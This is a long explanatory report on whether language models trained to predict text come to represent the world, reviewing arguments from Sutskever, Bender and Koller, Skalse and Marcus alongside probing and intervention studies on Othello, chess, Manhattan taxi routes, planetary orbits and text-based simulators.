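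Forecasts of this kind have been accurate. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) is written as a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic. The believer points out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. OpenAI made that prediction for the model's loss.

Particular abilities are much harder to forecast than loss. In OpenAI's tests, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions right about half the time and three-digit ones less than 10% of the time. The full model got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. The smooth loss curve did not show that this jump was coming or that it would be in arithmetic.

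*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tries to get around the problem by fitting a trend for how accuracy on each group of tests depends on loss, then using Kaplan's scaling law to estimate the loss of future models. The scaling law has a good record, but the trend linking accuracy to loss is separate and may change direction. Two models can also reach the same loss by predicting different tokens well.

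### From better prediction to a model of the world

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, is the best-known advocate of the view that falling loss means growing understanding. He explained it to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, the day after GPT-4's release in March 2023. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text "a projection of the world". With the unstated steps filled in, his argument is roughly this:

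1. People and events produce text and leave traces in it.
2. Some tokens are hard to predict without taking those people and events into account.
3. Training favours any adjustment that makes the correct tokens more probable.
4. Given enough varied text, representing what produced it is a cheaper way to predict it than memorising patterns of words.
5. So a network that predicts varied text well enough has come to represent the world behind it.

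Sutskever's example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the culprit. To predict that name, a reader must have followed the clues and worked out who had a reason to lie.

The story illustrates the second step, but it also shows how a predictor might name the culprit without following the plot. Crime writers like to choose the least likely suspect, and the training data may well include a plot summary of a famous novel. Sutskever told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". That claim depends heavily on how well the model predicts. It is hard to see how anything could name the culprit in every new detective novel without following the plots. But a real model has only reached some particular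 loss, and it could have done so partly by learning the habits of crime writers.

He had some evidence for a modest version of the claim. Before the first GPT, OpenAI researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that one unit tracked whether the review was favourable, although they hadn't trained it to do so. The reviewer's opinion is part of what produced the text, so this result fits his argument. But it is an easy case, because the reviewer's opinion affects word choice throughout a review.

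Sutskever's other example was that a model trained only on text could tell that red is closer to orange than to blue. He attributed this to visual information leaking slowly into text. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and needs eyes to learn about colour, while a model that reads trillions can learn some of it from words alone. He described this as an exchange rate between words and images, and agreed that vision would add things that text leaves out.

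How much of a world model would this be? Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, uses a scale proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, with the solar system as the example. At the bottom is a table of memorised answers. A map can show which planet is nearest the Sun, and an orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can also show where they will be next month. Only a simulator of gravity can answer what would happen if the Sun were 5% heavier. Knowing which colours are similar is like having a map. A world model in the sense used here has to predict what follows from an action, so it must be at least as good as the orrery within its subject, and often as good as the simulator. Mitchell knew of little evidence that language models contain detailed simulators. (Researchers have looked for orreries by training small networks on records of games such as Othello.)

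### Predicting a writer and being one

A common reply to Sutskever was that a system trained on human writing could at best write like a human. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that this confuses producing text with predicting it. Suppose a web page contains the line "8,051 = 83 × 97". Its author chose two prime numbers and multiplied them, which takes a few seconds. A predictor gets 8,051 first and has to factor it to give "83" a high probability. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product.

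The same asymmetry appears in less artificial text. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while a predictor has to guess the results from the description of the method. A person makes a slip of the pen without effort, but predicting which slip requires detailed knowledge of that person. A writer may spend a week on a paragraph, while the model has a fixed number of computing steps for each token.

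Yudkowsky is right that the training goal has no ceiling at human ability. Many readers accepted this but still objected to his claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human". As one commenter observed, being a human has no such ceiling either, because cleverer people are better at most of what people try to do. Training can also reward an ability without producing it. For example, the loss rewards factoring large numbers when the training text lists numbers with their prime factors, but Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't learn to do this for primes of any significant size.

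### Why a network might stop memorising

Sutskever's argument depends most on the claim that modelling the world becomes more efficient than memorising text. Gwern had already offered a reason to believe this in 2020, as part of what he called the scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning methods, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. On this view, developers don't need to design a reasoning module, because a big enough network will develop one when its training problems require it.

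Gwern starts by observing that "neural nets are lazy". A network learns surface patterns and memorised fragments first because they are the easiest to find. A small network, or one trained on a narrow set of examples, may learn nothing more. Varied data gives the network much more to memorise. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and 81 million ways to add two four-digit ones, and each further digit multiplies the count by 100, but the procedure of adding columns and carrying the one stays the same. At some point, the easiest way for the network to predict the answers is to learn that procedure.

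GPT-3's arithmetic results only partly fit this picture. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems it had used to test the model and found 17, so the model was not simply copying answers, although the search could have missed sums written in other ways. Some of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a digit. But accuracy fell from 80% on three-digit sums to about 25% on four-digit sums and under 10% on five-digit sums, and someone who had fully learned the procedure would not get worse so quickly. The model had apparently learned more than a table of answers but less than the full procedure for addition.

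Gwern also cites experiments on video games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others. With thousands of levels, they began to cope with new ones. This is good evidence that variety matters, but the same generator made all the levels, so the new ones differed from the training levels only in limited ways.

The essay is more cautious about GPT-3 itself than its reputation suggests. Gwern called the model an "idiot savant" of text, and a big part of the route to AGI but not all of it. He wrote that he had expected the scaling curves to start bending before 100 billion parameters. In a follow-up two years later, he wrote that "the curves have not bent".

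### What one fact is worth

The loss formula makes it possible to calculate how strongly training rewards a piece of knowledge. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on some fact about the world. Without the fact, a model gives the right token a probability of 50%; with it, 99%. Using logarithms to base 2, so that the result is in bits:

- gain on each such token = log₂(0.99 / 0.50) ≈ 0.99 bits
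- gain in average loss = 0.99 / 10,000 ≈ 0.0001 bits per token

Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 nats is about 2.8 bits, so learning the fact lowers it by less than one part in 25,000. By comparison, if one token in 20 is a comma to which the model assigns a probability of 50%, raising that probability to 52% lowers the average loss by nearly 0.003 bits, almost thirty times as much as learning the fact.

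This helps to explain why scale matters. Early in training, a model improves most by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. After that, more of the remaining loss comes from tokens that depend on knowledge. The hundredfold increase in computation in the table above would lower the loss by about 0.18 bits, as much as learning roughly 1,800 facts like this one. Each fact lowers the average loss only slightly, but this one would matter 100 million times in a trillion tokens of text.

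Most individual facts matter far less often. A fact that affects one token in a billion would come up only a thousand times in the same trillion tokens, and learning it would lower the loss by about a billionth of a bit. Shortcuts further weaken the incentive to learn such facts. If a rule of thumb raises the probability of the right token from 50% to 90%, it achieves about 85% of the possible reduction in loss, leaving only about 15% to be gained by learning the fact itself.

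So we should expect gaps, and they did appear. Patel's sceptic mentions that a model could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on such pairs in 2023. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Articles about film stars mention their mothers, but few texts start with the mother, so training rarely rewards predicting the star's name from the mother's.

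Marcello's *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* (2022) gives another example. Asked for a story about a goose who fails to prevent the end of the world, ChatGPT wrote that those who heard the goose's story would always remember him, even though the world had ended. Marcello concluded that such output is hollow words, with no picture of the world behind them except what the model can borrow from patterns in its training text. The calculation suggests a milder conclusion. Fallen heroes are remembered in nearly every story, so a model that expects this will rarely be wrong, and it could make this mistake while still keeping track of who is alive in ordinary plots.

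The sum is limited because it measures only the reward for knowledge, not how easily training finds it, and because it treats each fact as separate. A general idea, such as that dropped things fall, helps predict many different tokens, so its reward is the total of those small gains. This favours Sutskever's view, because training then rewards broad regularities about the world much more than isolated facts. It also suggests that a model's knowledge will be best on the subjects people have written most about.

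### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller rejected the whole approach in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

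The octopus can pass for B in small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with the kind of praise B gave earlier inventions, though it could not build one. Then A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, which are all A has. The octopus cannot help, because it does not know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between the form of words and what a speaker intends, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system given only the form has nothing from which to learn that link.

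The octopus story contains a prediction and a claim about meaning, and the prediction has not held up well. Current language models give usable advice about bears and sticks, because people have written a great deal about both. Bender and Koller could reply that their octopus had read only two people's messages, so the proper comparison is an emergency unlike anything in a model's training text. But that would make the barrier depend on how much the text covers and how far a model can combine what it has read, so it would no longer be absolute. Sutskever's example of colour shows that text can convey relations between things to a model that has never encountered the things themselves.

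The claim about meaning is harder to test. If meaning requires contact with what words refer to, a model trained only on text lacks it by definition, however good its advice. That definition may be right, but we can't infer from it what such a model will be unable to do. Bender and Koller also limited their claim to systems that learn from form alone, so it doesn't cover newer models that also learn from images.

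In a 2022 survey reported by Mitchell, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

### Lookup tables and ladders

In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Joar Skalse wrote out the usual case for scaling and looked for the weak steps. He was not defending his own view, and he thought neither short nor long timelines refuted. In his version of the argument, next-word prediction is "AI-complete", meaning that a system able to do it could do any other AI task, because one can type any question, followed by "Answer:", and ask for the next words. The argument's other premise is that models get steadily better at next-word prediction, on a trend that leads to at least human performance. Its conclusion is that scaling will eventually produce AGI.

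As Skalse points out, the trend had already passed that level. GPT-3, GPT-2 and even the first GPT all predicted the next word better than people do, but none of them could answer questions as well as a person. As the calculation about commas shows, a model can beat people on average by being slightly better at thousands of common patterns while doing much worse on the few tokens that require thought.

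Some readers thought the comparison unfair to people. Guessing the next token of a web page is unfamiliar to most people, and someone who is bad at it may be an excellent proofreader. This is a good reason not to conclude that the first GPT was better at language than a person. But the original argument still fails, because it assumed that matching people at this exercise would mean matching them at everything else.

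Skalse considered two repairs. One is to say that the trend continues far beyond the human level, until the model can answer any question. He objected by imagining a program that stores all its training text in a table and looks up what usually came next. Given unlimited text and storage, the table would also predict as accurately as required, so the repaired argument would prove that a lookup table can become AGI. In practice a lookup table never could, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of only 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

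Language models differ from the table because they cope with sentences that nobody has written before. But the example shows that the case for scaling must say how much data and computation it needs, not just that it will work eventually. Under Hoffmann's formula, halving the loss due to limited data takes about 12 times as much text. Patel's sceptic, using a rough estimate of what a model would need to write a scientific paper reliably, calculated that the world was short of text by a factor of 100,000.

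Skalse's other image is a ladder, which gets taller in exact proportion to the material used, so someone could propose to reach the Moon by building a very large one. This resembles Dreyfus's monkey in the tree, but adds that even steady progress with no sign of slowing doesn't guarantee reaching the goal. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because engineers know why such a ladder must collapse, while nobody has found a similar reason why a larger network must stop improving. Still, it shows that the reason for a trend matters as well as its smoothness.

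The other way to repair the argument is to say that a network that predicts text extremely well must contain the parts of an intelligent mind. One commenter argued that some text records people reasoning, so the simplest program that predicts such text would probably reason too. Skalse replied that training does not find the simplest program. A huge collection of rules of thumb could produce convincing text, somewhat as Watson combined many separate scores to win a quiz. Neither could settle the question by argument, because the answer depends on what training builds inside a network.

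*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* responds to the related complaint that predicting words is different from thinking. On one level of description, people also predict what they will sense next, and nobody concludes from this that they can't think. The essay is right that knowing a system's training goal doesn't tell us how the system meets it. This rebuts a bad argument against language models, but it isn't evidence in their favour.

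The sceptic in Patel's dialogue argues that the training process compressed the text, and the model is only the result. Knowing relativity does not make someone cleverer than Einstein was before he discovered it, so a model full of compressed knowledge may not be able to make discoveries. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt is a partial answer, because the finished model does some learning itself, but it kept none of what it learned once the examples were gone from the prompt.

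### Contests with objective rules

In a talk in February 2024, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed a thesis that avoids the question of understanding. It concerns any game or contest that meets three conditions:

- its rules are suitably objective;
- nobody designed it specifically to tell people from machines;
- an AI can have suitably many examples of play.

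Aaronson writes in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* that it is "only a matter of years" before AI on the current paradigm matches or beats the best human performance at any such contest.

He added that objective contests "might not exhaust what we care about", and gave the Beatles as an example. An AI that had studied their records might write 5,000 more songs in the style of "Yesterday", but most people would still ask whether it would have decided to write "A Day in the Life" when nobody had written anything like it. The Beatles changed what listeners thought a good song was. A contest needs its standard in advance, so in this report's terms the thesis covers games but not open-ended domains, where people can set new standards.

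Aaronson called his thesis falsifiable but admitted that it contained "several weasel phrases". A bigger weakness is that it has no deadline, so a machine that loses this year could still win later. He did set a deadline in a $100 bet with Ernest Davis that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This supports the thesis in a hard case, but Olympiad problems have unusually clear standards for a correct answer.

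Other positions from this period have also dated. *larger language models may disappoint you*, written when GPT-3 was the leading model, forecast that its successors would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and would remain weak at abstract reasoning. The Olympiad results are hard to reconcile with that forecast. Patel's sceptic said in December 2023 that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, could raise a model's underlying abilities. He also pointed to SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, on which GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude 2 4.8%. By late 2025, developers were reporting about 80% on a checked selection of those problems. Epoch AI notes in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Part of the rise may therefore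 be illusory, but few people would now call the models terrible at this work.

In 2023 Sutskever told Patel that the existing approach would go "really, really far" but was probably not quite the form that AGI would take, and he named reliability as the most likely reason for disappointment. In November 2025, by then running his own company, he said in Patel's second interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* treats this as undermining the idea that language models will scale to AGI, though it is less of a reversal than it sounds, given the doubts he had expressed in 2023.

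None of these later results cleanly tests whether predicting text is enough by itself, because developers had begun adding other kinds of training before GPT-4. By 2024, one reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called what a pure text predictor could achieve an academic question. The systems that did well at the Olympiad were first trained to predict text and then given a great deal of further training, much of it on problems whose answers a program could check.

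## Whether models trained on sequences recover the rules behind them, 2022 to 2026

Researchers looked inside networks to find out what training builds there, since argument could not settle the question. They began with board games because the rules are known and determine the exact position after any list of moves. A short program can therefore check, square by square, a claim that a network keeps track of the board. Nobody can do the same for a detective novel, because there is no agreed record of what a reader should have in mind at a given point.

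In these studies, researchers use games to test whether a network that learned only to predict moves has also recovered the board and its rules. The board stands in for the world, and the list of moves stands in for text. This purpose differs from Shannon's and IBM's, and how well the network plays hardly matters.

### Reading a board from a network's activity

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, played on an eight-by-eight board, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Each move was a single token naming a square, and the data included no description of the grid or of discs changing colour. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before training.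 The researchers also trained a network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

To find out how the network did it, they used probes. For every move it reads, the network computes 512 numbers, called its activity, at each of its eight layers. A probe is a small classifier that uses this activity to guess a fact about the situation, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. The researchers trained the probes on recorded activity paired with the true boards, left the network unchanged, and tested the probes on positions not used in training. At the best layer the probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26.2% on an untrained network. This comparison is essential because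 a probe also learns, and a powerful one might work out the board from traces of the moves.

Simpler probes, which could only add up the numbers with different weights, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that simple probes work much better when they are used to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. So a probe may fail only because the researcher looked for the information in the wrong form.

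A successful probe has a limitation too, which is that it shows the information is present but not that the network uses it. Exhaust smoke reveals how hard an engine is working, but blowing the smoke away does not slow the car. To test for use, researchers need an intervention, in which they change the activity and see whether the moves change to match. Li and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the activity x with the rule

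x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from a board with one square altered, and α sets the size of each step. They did this at several layers in turn, because later layers otherwise bring back some of the original board. Then they let the network finish and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

They ran 2,000 such tests. In half of them, the altered board could occur in a real game, and the edit reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions of the legal moves on that board from 2.68 to 0.12. In the other half, no sequence of legal moves could have produced the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorized the legal moves for these impossible positions. Within Othello, then, it had a world model in the sense used here, since it updated a representation of the board and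 used it to predict what could follow. Although it comes from a game with only 64 squares, this is the best evidence so far for Sutskever's claim that prediction can lead a network to represent whatever produced its data.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen. When trained on all the random games, each model had an error rate below 0.1%. The researchers then mapped the internal features of one model onto those of another and found matches of up to 99%, which they regard as considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes. The result suggests that different designs learn something in common, but this could be the board or merely the statistics of the moves. Agreement between two models also cannot show that either of them uses what they have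 both learned.

When asked for two moves in a row instead of one, the models trained on all the random games made errors 3 to 6% of the time, and those trained on about 140,000 championship games made errors 22 to 37% of the time. Learning language first didn't help much, and on the championship games, five of the seven models made more single-move errors if they had previously trained on ordinary text.

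### Directions that fail at the first detour

Choosing legal moves is a weaker test than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players continue until the grid is full. A program that ignores the game and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

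They prove that a model that correctly predicts which moves are legal after every possible sequence has recovered the rules. But a model that is almost always right may still be far from recovering them, since two positions can allow the same next moves and differ only many moves later. They therefore propose two tests that look further ahead, called compression and distinction. The compression test takes two different histories that lead to the same position and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different positions and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

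Their main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. They trained networks on taxi routes, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network trained on the shortest route between each pair of points, and another on routes that wandered at random.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
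|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

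Of the routes given by the network trained on shortest routes, 97% were the shortest possible. When the researchers gave each of its turns a 1% chance of being replaced with another legal turn, almost a third of its routes became invalid. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of journeys would include at least one detour. Apparently, a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

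Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. After forced detours, the network that Li's group had trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. In both cases, the network trained only on sensible choices was much more fragile, presumably because good routes and good games cover so few of the possible situations. KataGo's self-play had the same weakness. This matters for language models because most text also records what people chose to do, and much less often what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

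The researchers also took the network trained on random wandering and tried to draw the map its routes implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist, and they concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map. In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the same network in *World Modeling in Transformers* and reached a different conclusion. Using probes, they could read off the taxi's position at nearly every intersection. They then changed the position encoded in the network's activity to an intersection beside the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then took the correct final turn on at least one journey. They also found activity that encoded the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

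Their explanation for the impossible streets is that the network has learned a good map but loses track of its position on it. It has to store thousands of intersections in a limited set of numbers, so their representations overlap. On long journeys, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can become stronger. The network then picks a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Many of these turns are still legal, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations. The routes used to draw the strange map typically began 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 for the training routes.

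The compression score also measures something other than the map. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that ended at the same intersection. The network had the right position at the end of both histories in every pair, including 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came later, on the long, unusual journeys that the test required.

This convincingly answers the claim that the network had no proper map, but only for the network trained on random wandering, which was already fairly robust. The network that failed at a single detour may have had a worse map or hardly any map. Whether a network hasn't learned the streets or has lost track of its position makes little difference to a passenger, since either can cause wrong turns. But it affects what to expect from further training, because the two problems may have different remedies.

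### Good orbits without gravity

Vafa and other colleagues next asked whether a network could get from the movement of planets to the law behind it. The method in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) is to give a trained network a little data on a new task and see how it extrapolates. A network that had worked out Newton's mechanics should extrapolate in terms of forces, which follow the formula

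F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they then trained it a little further to report the forces, the formula that best fitted its answers looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the failure persisted with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data.

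The follow-up compares the network to Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained why they have that shape. The training rewarded only correct positions, and fitting an ellipse to a planet's past positions is enough to predict the next one. The ellipse alone is not enough to predict what would happen if the Sun were 5% heavier, so on Mitchell's scale the network had built an orrery rather than a simulator.

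In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues also found that Othello networks tended to treat two boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, much as the taxi network grouped intersections with the same legal turns. One would expect this because the training loss distinguishes situations only when they lead to different tokens.

These experiments show that a network trained on sequences can make excellent predictions without having found Newton's law, so we can't infer from low loss alone that a model knows the causes. They do not show that such a network could never find the law. Ordinary text has an advantage over lists of positions because it includes physics textbooks that state the law. But a model may learn to state the law without using it to predict how things move.

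### Provoking illegal moves at chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 small networks on chess, using six collections of games and four versions of the training goal. The networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests. Even at the lower rate, a player who makes 40 moves would make an illegal one in about one game in ten, if errors are independent.

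Each network then played against an attacker that always made legal moves. The attacker used the network's probabilities to choose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks was sound. One network, trained on ten million random games with standard next-token prediction, made an illegal move in 97% of games against this attacker and in 67% of games against an opponent that moved at random.

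A network trained on 16 million games between human players seemed much safer, and the attacker succeeded in only about 39% of games. The researchers suspected that this network was steering towards familiar positions, so they began the games with random legal moves. After 60 random moves, the attacker's success rate rose to 86%. Many of the networks also became unreliable as soon as a game went beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules of chess don't change at that point.

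More data made the networks more sound, but nobody knows how much data would eliminate the errors. An attacker with access to a network's probabilities also tests it more harshly than ordinary use does.

Balogh and Jelasity also report that, in most of the networks, the board a probe could extract had no causal role in choosing moves. They attacked the probe's board by choosing moves that made it less accurate, but this was ineffective at provoking illegal moves. In the networks with the largest collections, more than 80% of the illegal moves under this attack were also illegal on the probe's board, so the networks made them even though the probe could extract the information needed to rule them out. The changes in activity that would improve the probe's reading were also almost unrelated to those that would improve the move.

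This seems to contradict the Othello result, but the difference may come from which layers were tested. The chess probes read the last layer, where a network has nearly finished choosing its move. In Othello, the probes were most accurate one layer before the last, and the most effective edits began in the middle of the network. A chess network could use its representation of the board at an early layer and retain a copy at the end that no longer affects the move. To rule this out, one would have to edit the representation at the middle layers and see whether the moves change, as Li's group did with Othello. The evidence that the chess networks didn't use their board representations is therefore much weaker than the evidence against soundness.

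### Larger language models as simulators

Researchers can closely examine networks trained on a single game, but the dispute is about large models trained on text of every kind. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on several of these models, using puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. Yet when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same seating arrangements, it often accepted different further clues after each, so it scored only 0.21 on the compression test, which measures this consistency. The result may not hold for GPT-4's successors.

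Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied Othello, asked language models to simulate text-based worlds, including household tasks, simple science experiments and an online shop. The model received a history of actions and their results, followed by a new action, and had to predict what would happen.

| | Household tasks | Science experiments | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
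| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 46% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, trained on this task | 99.9% | 98.6% | 79% |

The score counted only exact matches, so GPT-5's large gains from three examples suggest that it had lacked the expected wording at least as much as knowledge of what happens when someone opens a drawer. Further training made even a small model almost perfect in the two worlds with simple rules, and it performed well on household layouts and room types it had not trained on. This is better evidence of a usable world model than a high quiz score, because the model had to predict the effect of an action.

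A simulator must also stay accurate over many steps. To test this, the researchers had other language models complete tasks inside the simulated world, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The replays succeeded 96% as often as direct attempts for household tasks, but only 67% as often for the shop, where the simulator had to invent search results. Starting the simulation with real search results raised the figure for one of the models from 56% to nearly 100%. The simulator had apparently learned how shopping works but had no information about what was in stock.

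The simulator helped somewhat even in the shop. Before buying an item, which ended the task, a model could simulate the purchase and reconsider if it was likely to be wrong. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34% and GPT-5's from 51% to 54%.

A model can represent a situation well without acting on that representation. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three medium-sized models playing games with hidden information, including a simple form of poker. In four of five comparisons, a probe could read facts such as the opponent's strategy from a model's activity more accurately than the model could state them when asked. When the researchers shifted the activity towards a different belief about the opponent, the model's choices in repeated two-action games moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared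 with 50% by chance. In poker, one model's choices hardly changed.

The model also strongly favoured whichever action the prompt listed first. When the best reply to the opponent's apparent strategy was listed first, the model often gave it a probability above 90%, but when it was listed second, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Anyone who judged such a model by its play alone would conclude that it had misidentified the opponent's strategy.

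Sobotka and colleagues describe the link between belief and action as weak, but this may be partly due to their method. Adding a probe's weights to a model's activity is a crude way to change a belief, and if the model's choices stay the same, the edit may simply have failed. When the researchers wrote the beliefs into the prompt, the choices changed much more, though the models did not consistently earn more points. In at least the two-action games, the prompt told the models to reply with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length before they act.

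### Marcus's argument and two replies

Marcus's case against language models depends heavily on chess. He points out that a model has read the rules and the records of many games, and can recite the rules correctly, but still makes illegal moves such as sliding a pawn sideways. A child who knew the rules and could see the board would not do this. Marcus concludes that the models have not learned a robust model of the game, and that they are unlikely to have one of the wider world, which is far more complicated.

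The record of general language models at chess is mixed. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had no publicly known special training for chess. He estimated its rating at about 1750, the level of a good club player, though roughly one game in six included an illegal move. OpenAI's chat models of the time played worse, even though they were better at conversation. In August 2025 the data-science platform Kaggle held a knockout tournament for eight general models. OpenAI's o3 won without losing a game, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, commentating, estimated its rating at around 1200. Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games by repeatedly proposing illegal moves. These results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but they show that by 2025 a model could be excellent at mathematics and still play chess like a casual amateur.

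Illegal moves show that part of a system is unreliable, but not which part. The taxi network took impossible turns even though it had an accurate map, and the models in Sobotka's experiments had good information about their opponents that barely affected their choices. A language model that moves a pawn sideways might have no internal representation of the board, might lose track of the position, or might represent it accurately but not use that information. Any of these failures would fit Marcus's claim that such systems lack "robust" models, and in that sense the evidence on small networks supports him. It does not support the stronger claim, which people often take from him, that these systems contain no models of anything.

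Defenders of language models reply that a result from a small network trained on one game reveals little about a large model trained on a wide range of text. They have a point, because the large model has also read explanations of the rules, can reason in writing, and has far more capacity. Scale helped in the small studies too, where more data made chess networks sounder. But the same objection applies to the Othello result, since that network was as small and narrowly trained as the ones that failed. The small networks also had an easier task in some respects, because their worlds were tiny, the rules never changed, and researchers could generate as many correct games as they liked. If predicting sequences leaves gaps even there, it would be surprising if a large model's picture of hospitals or companies had none. Only tests on large models can show how serious those gaps are.

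The other reply is that a language model need not choose the moves itself. It can write the rules of a game as a computer program, often called a code world model, and a planner can use that program to search through possible moves, much as Deep Blue or AlphaZero did. If the code is correct, it permits only legal moves and keeps an accurate record of the position. In October 2025 Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on ten games, four of which they had invented so that no model could have read about them. Gemini wrote the code from a description of the rules and some sample play. In nine of the ten games, the resulting system did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves.

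This largely defeats the argument from illegal chess moves as a claim about what AI systems can do. But it partly supports Marcus's view of networks, since he has long argued that they need explicit, symbolic models alongside them, and a program with a planner is one. The approach also depends on getting the program right. With a board game, one can run recorded games through the code and correct it wherever it differs from the record.

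Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, looked at what happens without that check. They gave five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, descriptions of nine simple games and asked for a formal model of each, listing the players, states, available actions, chance of each outcome and what every player could observe. Of 135 formal models, 134 ran properly, but only 28 matched the researchers' own version exactly. More often the language models added things. In a bidding game, for example, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the instructions ruled out, and its version grew to 101 states. Even a planner that searched this version perfectly could find the best strategy for a different game from the one described.

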